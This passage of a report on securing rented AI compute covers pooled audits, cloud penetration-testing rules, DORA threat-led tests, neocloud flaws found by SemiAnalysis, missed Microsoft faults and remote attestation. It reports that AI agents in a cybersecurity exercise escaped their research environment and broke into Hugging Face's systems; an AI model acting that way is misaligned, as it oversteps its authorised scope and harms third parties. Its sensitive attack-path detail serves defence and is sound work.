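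Labs would also need a suitable standard. The Cloud Controls Matrix is a reasonable base, but labs would want to add requirements for management controllers, for protecting model weights in memory and for disposing of failed AI chips. The banks' work on an addendum is a precedent.

The CCAG's practice of sharing all the evidence would be difficult for rival labs. Repair tickets and access logs could reveal how many chips a competitor rents, where they are and when more will arrive. A report describing a flaw in one lab's cluster would help anyone trying to steal its models, and each additional reader could leak it. Even joining the pool would reveal to the other labs which provider a company uses.

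Using an outside firm, as in London and the German insurance industry, would solve much of this problem. The firm could write one report on the shared systems for all the labs and a private annex for each. Each lab would have to disclose little more than its status as a customer, the security standard it wants and the kinds of attack it fears. The kinds of attack it fears are sensitive too, though less so than a map of the cluster. A provider that develops its own models, as Google does, would also want the firm to keep its chip designs from the labs.

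Competition law would limit how labs could organize a pooled audit, but it probably wouldn't prevent one. EU and US law both restrict agreements between competitors, and exchanging confidential information about prices, capacity or plans can be illegal even if nobody agrees to fix a price. A report on door locks and access rights contains little such information if the auditor removes chip numbers and delivery dates. The labs could also point to a plausible public benefit, since a theft of model weights might harm many people besides the lab.

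Joint bargaining is riskier. If the leading labs told a provider that none of them would sign a lease without a particular audit clause, the provider could complain of a boycott by some of its largest customers. Banks rarely need to make such a threat, because their regulators already require the clause, and DORA expressly permits them to audit together. Labs have neither advantage, but they could reduce the risk by following the CCAG's approach, in which each institution first obtains an audit right in its own contract and only then joins the others to use it. However, a lab that can't obtain the right alone would then have no audit right to combine with the others'.

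## Penetration tests run by customers

A lab with no audit right can still run penetration tests on its own part of a cloud. AWS, Microsoft and Google all let customers test systems they control without a special contract clause or notice to the provider. But this permission covers little beyond the customer's own environment.

### What the hyperscalers allow

Cloud providers used to require customers to get permission before a penetration test because they couldn't tell a test from an attack. AWS explained in an early blog post that testing normally broke its acceptable use policy, and that it had created an approval procedure so its staff wouldn't respond as if the customer's servers were under attack. Microsoft dropped the requirement for Azure in June 2017. AWS did the same in early 2019, according to *Support*, a Rhino Security Labs page about the old request form. Under the guidance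 for Microsoft Azure in China, customers still need to apply for approval at least seven days before a test.

AWS now lets customers test resources in their own accounts without approval, as long as the service is on its list. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, says the list includes rented servers, databases and container services, so a lab can check its servers for known flaws without applying. But customers must apply for anything AWS calls a simulated event, including a red-team exercise, in which testers imitate a real adversary and try to reach a goal without the defenders stopping them. A lab that wants to rehearse the theft of its own weights therefore probably has to apply.

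Microsoft's rules of engagement, which apply to both customers and independent researchers, are more permissive. Microsoft encourages testers to try to break out of certain shared services, such as Azure Functions, which runs small programs for many customers. A tester who gets out must stop immediately and report it. Microsoft also encourages customers to open trial accounts and check whether one account can reach another. A customer that hires a testing firm must authorize the firm in writing, because Microsoft won't do so on the customer's behalf. Microsoft may interrupt even a legitimate test, so the testers should keep the authorization at hand.

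Microsoft's rules also mention model weights. An earlier edition, *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, banned extracting them outright. The current edition lists them as an example of data that testers may not take without permission. A lab can presumably try to extract its own weights from its own Azure account without being detected, which may be the most useful test it could run there.

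Google tightened its rules on penetration testing in 2025. Under its *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers needn't announce a test if it affects only their own projects and follows the acceptable use policy. The July 2025 edition of that policy (Google, 2025) did not mention testing, but by October Google (2025) had banned testing its services for vulnerabilities unless the customer's contract expressly permits it. In the FAQ, Google still asks customers to report any flaws they find through its Vulnerability Reward Program. A customer that accidentally finds a flaw while testing its own project therefore faces little risk, but it should get written permission before deliberately looking for flaws in Google's systems.

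| Question | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for an ordinary test | None | None | None |
| What customers may test | Their own resources on listed services | Azure resources they own | Their own projects |
| Load tests | Within set limits; larger ones need a request 14 business days ahead | Allowed on the customer's own applications | No separate rule, but no disruption to other customers |
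| Denial-of-service tests | Approved partners, with traffic limits | Approved partners only | No separate rule, but no disruption to other customers |
| Other tenants | Off limits | Off limits without their explicit permission | Off limits |
| Control plane | Off limits | No action beyond initial proof of a flaw | Off limits unless the contract permits testing |
| Reporting a flaw | AWS Security, immediately | Microsoft Security Response Center, immediately | Vulnerability Reward Program |

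In a denial-of-service test, testers flood a system with traffic to see whether it stays up. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* requires an approved partner to run the test, limits the traffic to 20 gigabits per second and allows AWS to stop the test at any time. The results are AWS's confidential information. These limits matter to a lab whose chatbot has to stay online but make little difference to one worried about theft.

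### Tests run by AI

AI agents can now run some of these tests. On March 31, 2026, AWS (2026) announced that penetration testing by AWS Security Agent was generally available. The agent works on AWS, other clouds and customers' own premises. It tests web applications for common flaws, and most tests finish within 16 hours.

The customer must first prove that it controls the target, either by adding a record to the target's domain or by publishing a code that AWS supplies. The system blocks requests to addresses outside the agreed list, and AWS ends the account's running tests if it detects abuse. AWS also advises customers to test a copy of their application before it goes live, because an agent may have unexpected effects. A lab could use the tool on the web services through which people reach its models, but not on the host's control plane, because the lab couldn't prove that it controls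 the plane.

Among the hyperscalers, only Google appears to have changed its general rules in 2026 to mention AI agents. The February 9 edition (Google, 2026) has no clause on them. The current policy expressly covers customers' use of agents, so a customer can't avoid the ban on testing Google's services by having an agent do the work. The new clause doesn't create separate rules for AI-run tests. Microsoft had no separate rules for them either as of July 2026, though it prohibits automated testing that generates excessive traffic. The general acceptable use policy from AWS (2021) is older than these agents.

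All these rules depend on the tester stopping at the right moment, and an AI agent may not. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 escaped from the company's research environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A human tester would have known that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A lab that uses AI agents to attack its own cluster should therefore block their access to everything else, as well as giving them instructions.

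### A path into the management network

Suppose a lab rents a dedicated cluster from Microsoft, and its testers scan the network from one of the lab's servers. They expect to find only the lab's machines, but a badly configured switch also lets them reach the login page of a management controller. They want to know whose server it controls, how many other controllers they can reach and whether a leaked password would let them in.

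Microsoft's rules forbid the testers to investigate any of this. Once they have initial proof of a flaw, they may not map the internal network, use credentials that aren't theirs or move on to another system. This applies even though the lab has reserved the cluster, because the controllers still belong to Microsoft. In an example from the earlier edition of the rules, a tester could show that a flaw gave administrator access to a database, but could not use that access to run commands on the machine. The lab's testers should therefore save the reply, note the time and the server they used, and report the flaw at once.

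On AWS, the lab would also have to stop, because the management network isn't part of its account. On Google Cloud, it could continue only if its contract expressly allowed that. If a neocloud has no published testing rules, the lab needs permission in its contract or from the provider's security team. In colocation, the lab normally owns the servers and the management network, so it can authorize its testers to continue until they reach the landlord's equipment.

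Providers have good reasons to make testers stop. A tester who logs in to the wrong controller could switch off another customer's server or read its data. The provider's security team would also have to work out whether the activity was a test or a theft, and a real thief could claim to be a tester.

But if the lab stops, it won't know whether the path leads to its own servers or whether someone has already used it, and it needs to know both to decide what to do with its weights. The lab can configure its servers not to send traffic to the management network, but this doesn't protect the controllers from anyone else who can reach them. Only Microsoft can check the controllers' logs, and Microsoft will also judge how serious its own mistake was. If the lab has the right to audit after a suspected incident, it can ask to see the logs. Otherwise it must trust Microsoft's answer or move its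 weights elsewhere.

A lab can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on a procedure before the test. The contract could require the provider to put an engineer on a call within an hour of a report. The engineer could check which controllers belong to the lab and let the testers continue against only those, while watching for effects on other customers. A lab with enough leverage may get such a right, as OpenAI did in its contract with CoreWeave.

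### Threat-led tests under DORA

DORA gives EU financial firms a legal route past this boundary by requiring their providers to take part in threat-led penetration tests. Articles 26 and 27 govern these tests, which are long simulated attacks based on research into who is likely to attack a firm and how.

The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.26* explains that financial authorities choose which firms must run these tests by considering each firm's impact, its importance to financial stability and its technology risks. The smallest firms are exempt. A chosen firm must run a test at least every three years, though its authority can ask it to test more or less often.

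Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and take place on live production systems. The firm must also identify the outsourced systems that support those functions, as Cyberday's *Article 26* sets out. A bank therefore can't ignore its payment system just because it runs on Azure. The authority checks what the bank chooses to test.

A small control team manages the test. The detailed rules, in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190, allow this team to include the provider's staff if relevant to the test's scope. Under Article 27, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a bank may use its own testers in some cases, but an outside company must then supply the research on likely attackers. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks without the defenders' knowledge, according to the online guide *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*. Afterwards,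 the testers and defenders work through the attack together, and the authority issues a formal attestation.

For example, the research might suggest that criminals are bribing cloud engineers. The testers could then act as a bribed Azure engineer, starting with that engineer's access. An ordinary customer test couldn't include this, because Microsoft's rules forbid using its credentials. In a threat-led test, Microsoft's members of the control team could provide a suitable account, keep the test secret from the rest of Microsoft's staff and stop the attack if it risked affecting another customer. Microsoft would have to agree to the scenario, but the bank would be asking for help with a test that the law requires.

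A provider may reasonably worry about the number of tests. If 13 banks tested the same control plane one after another, for 12 weeks each, the simulated attacks would last three years, by which time the first bank would be due to test again.

DORA allows a pooled threat-led test instead only if the provider's participation is reasonably expected to harm the quality or security of its services to customers outside DORA's scope, or the confidentiality of data related to those services. Lower cost alone isn't a sufficient reason, although banks do use pooled audits to share costs. The bank and the provider must also agree in writing. The provider then hires an external tester, and one designated financial firm directs the test for the others. Each firm in the pool can count it as its own test.

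An AI lab that shares a hyperscaler's control plane with banks is the kind of outside customer this exception protects. But the lab can't direct the test, and DORA gives it no right to see the results. Article 27 also requires firms' contracts with external testers to ensure that handling the results doesn't create new risks.

The pooled arrangement can also give the testing firm a reason to be lenient, because the provider hires the firm and the firm may want more work from it. The designated bank's control over the test reduces this risk if the bank knows enough about the provider's systems to notice a lenient test.

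### Bug bounties, test summaries and joint exercises

AI labs have no equivalent of DORA, so they mostly rely on other people to test the provider's own systems. Researchers have for years reported flaws to Microsoft and Google through bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for such reports. Microsoft handles thousands of reports a year from its own engineers and independent researchers (Microsoft, 2026). It widened its bounty program in December 2025, and Gallagher (2025), a vice president at its security response center, promised rewards for important work that no existing bounty covered.

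Nanos and colleagues report that Microsoft's and Google's largest bug bounties reach six figures, while AWS and Oracle are less generous. AWS takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability-reporting programs for others, according to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* page. Most neoclouds offer researchers much less. Together was the only one that Nanos and colleagues knew to pay bounties, and the others offered a contact address at best. Dell and Supermicro, which make servers, accept reports about management controllers and other firmware but don't pay for them.

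A bug bounty can attract hundreds of skilled people, far more than a lab could hire. But they can test only systems they can access. A researcher with a trial account may find a flaw in the control plane that protects every customer, but can't examine a cluster reserved for a lab. The company that pays the bounty also sets the rules. According to Nanos and colleagues, the chipmaker AMD changed its rules after a researcher had reported a serious flaw, and the change cost him $10,000. A program that treats researchers this way may receive fewer reports, and customers might wrongly take that as a sign of good security.

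Customers can also ask for a summary of the provider's own penetration tests, which is sometimes their only choice. AWS doesn't let customers test Connect Customer, its contact-center service, because of the risk of damage. It points to its own testing routine and tells customers with security requirements to ask their account team.

A useful summary gives the dates, the tester's name, the systems covered, the number of serious findings and whether anyone checked the repairs. If a neocloud's summary reports no serious flaws after two weeks of testing, but the testers attacked only the customer website, the lab has learned nothing about the management network. The lab should ask for the scope before it asks for the result. It should also find out whether the testers started from the internet or from inside a customer's server, where an attacker who had taken over another customer's account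 would start.

European banks may be able to use third-party certificates for their ordinary annual testing. FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, allows this if the tester is independent and suitably qualified. The certificates don't replace a threat-led test for firms that must run one.

In a joint exercise, the lab's testers try to move from a rented server to a controller while the provider's engineers check whether their alarms detect the attempt. A lab can learn more from this than from a summary because the exercise tests its actual cluster. The provider can also stop the test before it harms anyone. AWS requires an application for exercises that combine attackers and defenders.

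The safest time for a joint exercise is before the provider hands over a new cluster. No weights are on the machines yet, and restarting a server won't interrupt a training run. The lab can also withhold acceptance until the provider fixes what the testers find. However, the provider may still change switches, passwords and firmware before the cluster goes into service, so the lab should repeat the most important tests afterwards.

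### What SemiAnalysis found at neoclouds

Nanos and colleagues provide the broadest public evidence of what a customer can find. From April to July 2026, they tested neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, for SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX rating. They examined 32 clusters at 25 providers extensively and reviewed others more lightly.

The team tested clusters supplied by the providers, working from a customer's position. They compared the installed software with published minimum versions, looked for configuration mistakes and tried to reproduce known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. They interviewed customers and providers about how the systems worked. They used AI models to help write tests but didn't look for new kinds of flaw, so a patient attacker could probably have found more.

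The weaknesses included:

- management networks that customers could reach
- networks and storage that did not properly separate one customer from another
- monitoring systems that revealed other customers' activity
- outdated software that let a program escape from its container, the software wrapper meant to isolate it, and take control of the machine underneath
- shared control software that let one customer run commands in another's environment

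At one provider, a monitoring dashboard showed the testers another customer's machine. They told the provider, kept looking, and found that the key their dashboard used gave access to read records from every customer, including banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The records included details such as chip use and project names. Microsoft's rules would have required the testers to stop when they first saw another customer's machine. If they had, the provider might have fixed the dashboard and left the far more dangerous key in place. But the banks and the intelligence agency had not agreed to let a research firm look at their records.

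In another case, the team ended the test sooner, after a mistake in the settings of a cluster's internal network let them see 532 host names and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. They told the provider how to fix the settings.

The most serious case involved several small faults at one provider. Customers shared both machines and control software, some of the software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules didn't separate customers correctly. The testers worked out that one customer could run commands in another's environment. To prove this without attacking a real customer, they asked the provider for a second account and attacked that. Microsoft recommends this method, and a lab could use it at any provider willing to open a second account. Another customer on the same system sold access to AI models, so an attacker might have been able to read its users'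 prompts or alter the replies.

Nanos and colleagues gave the providers 90 days to repair each flaw, and eventually either confirmed each fix themselves or received written confirmation. When a provider was slow or hostile, they warned its customers and investors. An ordinary customer bound by a confidentiality clause might be unable to apply that pressure. One provider's marketing team had twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding from its previous round of tests because the finding could damage the brand.

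The article's title claims that most neoclouds have poor security, but the article does not say how many of the 25 providers had each weakness. Its authors also sell research on this industry, so they benefit commercially from a dramatic result. Some of the Azure machines they tested had an outdated Nvidia driver, so not all the problems were limited to neoclouds. Even so, the individual cases are detailed and hard to dismiss. The providers knew that a reviewer would be using these clusters and had good reason to present them well, though one blamed a missing network protection on the rush to deliver the machines.

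Slow patching is probably a common cause. Only a few neoclouds tracked security announcements automatically. Most of the others installed patches monthly or less often, which gives attackers weeks to use a flaw after its details become public.

Frontier labs avoid some of these problems by renting bare metal and, according to Nanos and colleagues, generally giving the neocloud's operators only read access to the labs' systems. If a lab shares no machines with other customers, none of them can escape from a container into its server. But the lab may still share a management network or monitoring system with them. On one cluster, a single key belonging to the provider opened every server with full administrator rights, so anyone who stole it could have taken whatever was on the servers.

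Bare metal can make one weakness worse. Many AI servers have network cards containing a small computer that enforces the separation between customers. By default, the card accepts changes from whoever administers the server, and on bare metal that is the customer. The testers found at least one server where this connection between server and card had been left open. A previous customer could have altered the card's software, and the alteration would survive when the provider wiped the server for the next customer. The new customer can check from its own server whether the connection is open, without entering the provider's network, but it needs the provider to inspect the card for earlier tampering or reinstall its software.

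## What audits and inspections have missed

Auditors examine the hyperscalers every year, yet some serious faults have lasted through several audits. Three cases at Microsoft are documented well enough to consider whether a customer with its own audit, inspection or testing rights would have found the faults. A visit to a data center would not have revealed any of them. An audit or a test might have, but only if someone had thought to examine the right system.

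| Case | Customer's audit | Site visit | Penetration test | Who found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Possibly, if it covered logins for consumer accounts | No | Probably not | A customer, from its own logs |
| Engineers in China, 2025 | Yes, by checking who requested maintenance | No | Only a test of the staff who supervised them | Journalists |
| Azure Cosmos DB, 2021 | Unlikely | No | Yes | Outside researchers |

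### The theft of email from Exchange Online

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts.

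When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Exchange Online checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. The hackers had stolen a signing key, so they could forge tokens without knowing anyone's password.

The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, but Exchange Online accepted it for government departments too. *Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, explains that in 2022 the Exchange developers assumed that a shared software library made a check it did not make.

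Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* on Azure, a Type 2 report by the accounting firm Deloitte, covers October 2022 to September 2023, which includes the whole intrusion. Deloitte gave a favorable opinion and listed four exceptions, which are tests that a control failed. But the report excludes both Office 365 (the product family that includes Exchange Online) and the system that checks consumer logins. The login system's exclusion appears more than 50 pages in, within a description of the Azure web portal. Exchange Online has separate audits, according to Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 Type 2* page.

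In the Azure report, Microsoft also stated that it had identified no significant incidents caused by failed controls during the period. That may be accurate for the systems the report covers, but a customer who relied on it would not have learned that hackers had spent weeks reading US government email on another part of Microsoft's cloud.

Deloitte tested the right kind of control, checking whether Microsoft replaced keys and other secrets on schedule. One of the nine it sampled was overdue, so it tested 16 more from later in the period and found no problems. Even if the report had covered consumer logins, sampling might have missed the stolen key. If a provider has 10,000 secrets and one is dangerously old, a random sample of 25 has a 0.25% chance of including it. An auditor who asked for a list of every active signing key, sorted by age, could have found the old key quickly.

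A customer's auditor could have asked for that list too, but had little reason to. Consumer keys weren't meant to give access to government email, and the Board found that US government security requirements did not consistently include sound key management. A penetration tester probably couldn't have exposed the flaw either, because the attack required a forged token, and only someone with the key could make one.

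The State Department discovered the intrusion through a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," that raised an alert when its mailbox logs looked unusual. It had those logs only because it paid for a premium license. The Board recommended that providers supply such logs at no extra charge, keep them for at least six months and record the provider's own access to customers' data in them. For an AI lab, a continuous record of who has accessed its machines may be more useful than another yearly inspection.

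Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but it lacked the necessary logs and still didn't know when the Board finished its review. A customer with audit rights couldn't have obtained those missing logs either, so a contract has to require the provider to create and keep important records as well as show them. The Board suggested keeping records of access to a signing key for at least two years after the key expires.

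The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other large providers had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues, so it can reject one it never issued. Without visiting a site, a customer could have asked each provider whether it would notice a forged token. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had since seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security.

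### Engineers in China on Defense Department systems

In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who work with its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft had therefore used "digital escorts," Americans with security clearances whom it hired to enter the engineers' commands for them, for nearly a decade.

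An engineer would describe the job in an online meeting and send the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the government's cloud. One staffing company advertised for escorts at $18 an hour and treated technical skills as desirable but not essential. An escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training and that a separate internal process reviewed requests. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers misused the arrangement, but senior officials did not know who was maintaining some of their most sensitive systems.

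Those systems had passed several assessments. Microsoft paid a company called Kratos to guide it through the original government approvals and to assess it every year. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Its 125-page security plan from February 2025 described escorts about two-thirds of the way through. The plan mentioned that they accompanied "non-screened personnel" but not that some of these people were foreigners working abroad. The department's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan.

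A former Microsoft employee accused Kratos of delivering the result Microsoft paid for. Kratos strongly denied this, and said its work determines whether a company has documented its security controls accurately. Kratos did have a conflict of interest, but the failure could have happened without one. Microsoft's description of the escorts was accurate but incomplete, so an assessor who checked only its accuracy could have passed it in good faith.

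This is the fault a customer's audit could have found most easily. Ordinary questions would probably have been enough, although John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question." An auditor could have picked 20 maintenance requests and asked who made each one, from which country, and who typed the commands. One staffing company's escorts alone handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China, so a sample of their work would soon have included some.

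The auditor could also have checked whether the escorts were technically qualified, as federal guidance calls for. A former Microsoft engineer said that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. A tester could easily have checked this by sending an escort a harmless script with a misleading name and seeing whether the escort ran it.

Officials had raised the issue years earlier. According to Indy Crowley, who handled the government approvals for Microsoft, they asked who would be "behind the curtain" and suggested that the company hire US citizens. He told them it would cost too much. Sherman, who later held the department's top technology post, had never heard of the escorts. A customer that accepts a compromise like this needs to write it down and check it every year, or the people who understood the risk will leave and their successors won't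 know to ask about it.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems that July, after the arrangement became public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the systems, as ProPublica reported, and he ordered a review. In September the department banned cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Suppliers must also keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers. That rule may be more useful to auditors than the ban because it gives them records to check. It also implies that engineers in other countries may still do some of the work, despite Hegseth's statement.

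Microsoft later confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds. An AI lab should therefore ask its host for a list of everyone who can cause a command to run on its machines, including people who send commands through someone else.

### A flaw in a shared database service

In August 2021, researchers at Wiz said they had been able to obtain the keys to thousands of other customers' databases in Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. With a key, they could have read, changed or deleted a customer's data. As ordinary customers, they had used Microsoft's notebook tool for analyzing data and found a way from their own notebook into the shared system behind it. Microsoft disabled the tool within two days of their report and advised affected customers to replace their keys. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

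Deloitte's 2022–23 report covers Cosmos DB, and earlier Azure reports probably did too. In it, Microsoft says that it has rules for separating customers' data and that an independent firm performs a penetration test at least once a year. But Deloitte's own work consisted of interviews, observation, reading documents and repeating procedures. These methods can confirm that a penetration test took place, but are unlikely to reveal a flaw that the testers missed.

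A customer's audit would have had the same weakness, but a customer's penetration test could have found the flaw, since the researchers needed only a customer's access. Microsoft's current rules would require testers to stop once they had initial proof, which in this case would have been enough to get the tool disabled. SemiAnalysis's testers found comparable flaws at neoclouds using the same general approach.

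Microsoft had to tell customers about this flaw because customers had to replace their keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board observed that providers do not always publish flaws in their own infrastructure when customers don't need to act, so there may be similar cases that outsiders have never heard of.

### The limits of periodic checks

Repeating the same audits every month would probably not have caught these problems, because the auditors weren't examining the parts that were wrong. A yearly audit can miss changes made after the auditors leave, but these problems lasted long enough for auditors to find them. The escort system lasted about ten years, and the stolen signing key was more than two years overdue for retirement.

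Timing matters more for catching an intruder. The hackers had access to some Exchange Online mailboxes for at least six weeks. If auditors visit for five days each year, on dates unrelated to an attack, their visit has about a one-in-eight chance of overlapping with a six-week intrusion. They would also have to look at the right logs. Auditors can study older records only if the provider has kept them.

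An audit of Microsoft 365, the current name for most of Office 365, shows how much a short visit has to cover. In February 2025, the certification company BSI spent five days checking the service against five international standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 (Read, 2025, *Assessment Report*). Three lead auditors worked from samples of evidence and found no failures to meet the standards. The audit took place at Microsoft's headquarters, but the certificates cover the service worldwide, because Microsoft manages it centrally.

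The auditors treated Azure AD, the login service that Microsoft 365 depends on, as out of scope. Deloitte's reports on Azure cover it separately, so this isn't necessarily a gap. But a customer that wants to know whether someone could forge a login must combine reports that different auditors wrote for different purposes, and work out whether anyone examined the connection between the two systems. The hackers in 2023 got in through that kind of connection.

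### What the standards leave out for AI clusters

An auditor usually works from a standard, so a risk that the standard omits may go unexamined. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from a US think tank, compares widely used standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. The standards include SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, the Cloud Security Alliance's control catalogs and several publications by NIST, the US standards agency. The analysis concludes that they work well for the environments their authors had in mind, but that AI training isn't one of them. The main gaps are:

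- Ordinary defenses concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves a data center. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between the chips, often with no point at which a security device could inspect it.
- An attacker who takes over the management network, including the servers' management controllers, could spread through the whole cluster.
- AI chips, network cards and switches all have their own firmware. Only a few companies make them, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security.
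- During training, a lab regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that let it restart after a fault. A thief can carry one away like any other copy of the model, yet the standards don't adequately cover who may read or alter it.
- Monitoring tools made for office networks may not cope with a cluster's traffic, and stopping a training run to investigate an alert wastes expensive computing time.
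- Outside classified facilities, standards rarely require enough protection against spies who pick up signals that equipment gives off.

These gaps could make a favorable report misleading. Suppose a provider's policy restricts who can access "customer data," but its staff treat checkpoints as temporary system files. An auditor could sample the customer data, find that every permission is correct and never ask who can copy the checkpoints.

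The Foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements for AI clusters, with the strictest protection for checkpoints and the management network. SL5, a proposed standard, addresses some of the same problems. A lab with an audit right can give its auditor its own list of requirements without waiting for either.

The analysis covers data centers that a single company owns and uses for training. Rented clusters are harder to secure because each company involved could meet its own standard and assume that another was protecting the connection between them.

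### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives a customer evidence between audits. A machine signs a statement of the software it runs, and the customer checks the statement from somewhere else. A typical check works as follows:

1. The server contains a security chip, or a protected part of its processor, with a secret signing key that the manufacturer has certified.
2. As the server starts, each program calculates a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The chip combines each fingerprint with the value it already holds: new value = H(old value, fingerprint). H is a hash function, a calculation whose result changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. Nobody can swap a program or alter the order without changing the final value.
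3. The lab sends the server a random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the final value together with the random number.
5. The lab checks the signature and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the model weights.

A lab can repeat this check as often as it likes. When the server in rack 41 restarted unexpectedly in the earlier example, the lab could have checked the server's startup software within minutes instead of waiting for an auditor. The check covers only the components that the chip measures, so management controllers and network cards may need separate attestation.

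Providers also offer to check a machine's evidence for the customer. Microsoft has a service that compares the evidence with the customer's policy and issues a token confirming the result. This is convenient, but a lab that worries about its provider's staff should check the original evidence itself.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe, so it would not have prevented any of the three failures at Microsoft. Exchange Online was running the software that Microsoft intended, and that software contained the flaw. The lab also needs to know the expected values, which it normally gets from the provider or manufacturer. An auditor who can read the source code can help establish whether the approved version is safe.

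### Why physical inspection still matters

Attestation also depends on the hardware being secure. Newer processors offer a trusted execution environment, which encrypts data in memory to keep it from others, including the machine's owner. A lab could use one to run a model on a host's server without trusting the host's staff. In 2025, *TEE.fail*, a paper from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed how to defeat this protection on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine and some inexpensive equipment. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relies on those processors.

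An attacker could therefore present the lab with a valid-looking attestation from a machine whose secrets were no longer safe. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. That limit is reasonable for a chipmaker, but a host's technicians have the physical access these attacks require, so attestation is not a good reason for a lab to give up its inspection right.

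It can, however, let inspectors spend less time on software and more time looking for signs that someone has opened or altered a server. When the provider installs the cluster, an inspector can record the identity of each processor and put tamper-evident seals on the cases. The lab should then accept signed statements only from the recorded processors, which makes it harder for an attacker to substitute a machine somewhere else. On later visits, inspectors can check the seals and compare the repair records with the camera recordings.

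Inspectors who open only a few machines will probably miss an attack that altered only a few. If an attacker has altered five of 1,000 servers and an inspector opens 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is about 23%. If the attacker has altered only one, it is 5%. Checking the seals on all 1,000 takes less work per machine and doesn't interrupt the servers, though a skilled attacker may be able to replace a seal. Attackers may also remove any equipment they added before the visit, so the lab still needs cameras and a record of every time a server goes offline.

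### Repairs that never become public

Judging audits by well-known failures is unfair in one important way. When an auditor finds a fault and the provider fixes it, outsiders seldom hear about it. The four exceptions in Microsoft's SOC 2 report are rare examples that outsiders can read about:

- Microsoft had not changed the passwords on 13 of 27 sampled network devices on schedule. Deloitte found no further problems in nine devices that it tested later.
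- One of nine sampled secrets was overdue for replacement. Microsoft deleted or replaced it, and the engineering team then reviewed all its other secrets.
- One of 56 sampled software patches was missing. Microsoft installed it and changed the team's patching process.
- A bug had stopped Microsoft from enforcing the usage limits on one of six sampled services. Microsoft fixed it.

The overdue secret was the same kind of fault as the old signing key in the Exchange Online case. Nobody can know whether it would have led to a break-in, so the auditors get no credit for preventing one. Members of the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group also press providers to fix the faults they find, and keep the details confidential. Audits probably deter carelessness too, though no one has published a good measure of this.

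Three failures are also not enough to calculate how often audits catch serious faults. That would require both the number of such faults that auditors found and the number they missed, and providers publish neither.

In all four exceptions, however, Microsoft had failed to follow its own procedures. Auditors are well placed to notice such failures, because they can compare what staff did with what the rules require. The digital escorts were following procedure when they relayed commands for engineers abroad, so an assessor checking whether staff followed procedure would have found nothing wrong. A customer with its own audit right can also ask whether the procedure is safe enough for what it stores in the cloud.

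## What published AI computing contracts allow

OpenAI's *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, one of its hosts, gives OpenAI the right to carry out test attacks on CoreWeave's systems. The two chief executives signed the agreement, which covers bare metal servers, in May 2025, and CoreWeave filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. It is the best public evidence of what a frontier lab can obtain from a neocloud, although CoreWeave left out some passages and the text of the attachments. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta and several data center lease documents are also public, with parts missing.

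### OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems

Section 4(b) of the agreement covers attempts by OpenAI to "probe, scan, penetrate, or test the vulnerability" of CoreWeave's systems, attempts to get past logins and other security measures, and research on malicious software. The section sets out what must happen if OpenAI does these things and then refers to "the foregoing right to conduct Customer Security Testing," but it never plainly states that OpenAI may do them. CoreWeave would find it hard to argue that no such right exists, but a lab that copies the clause should state the right directly.

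The right comes with conditions:

- OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the results.
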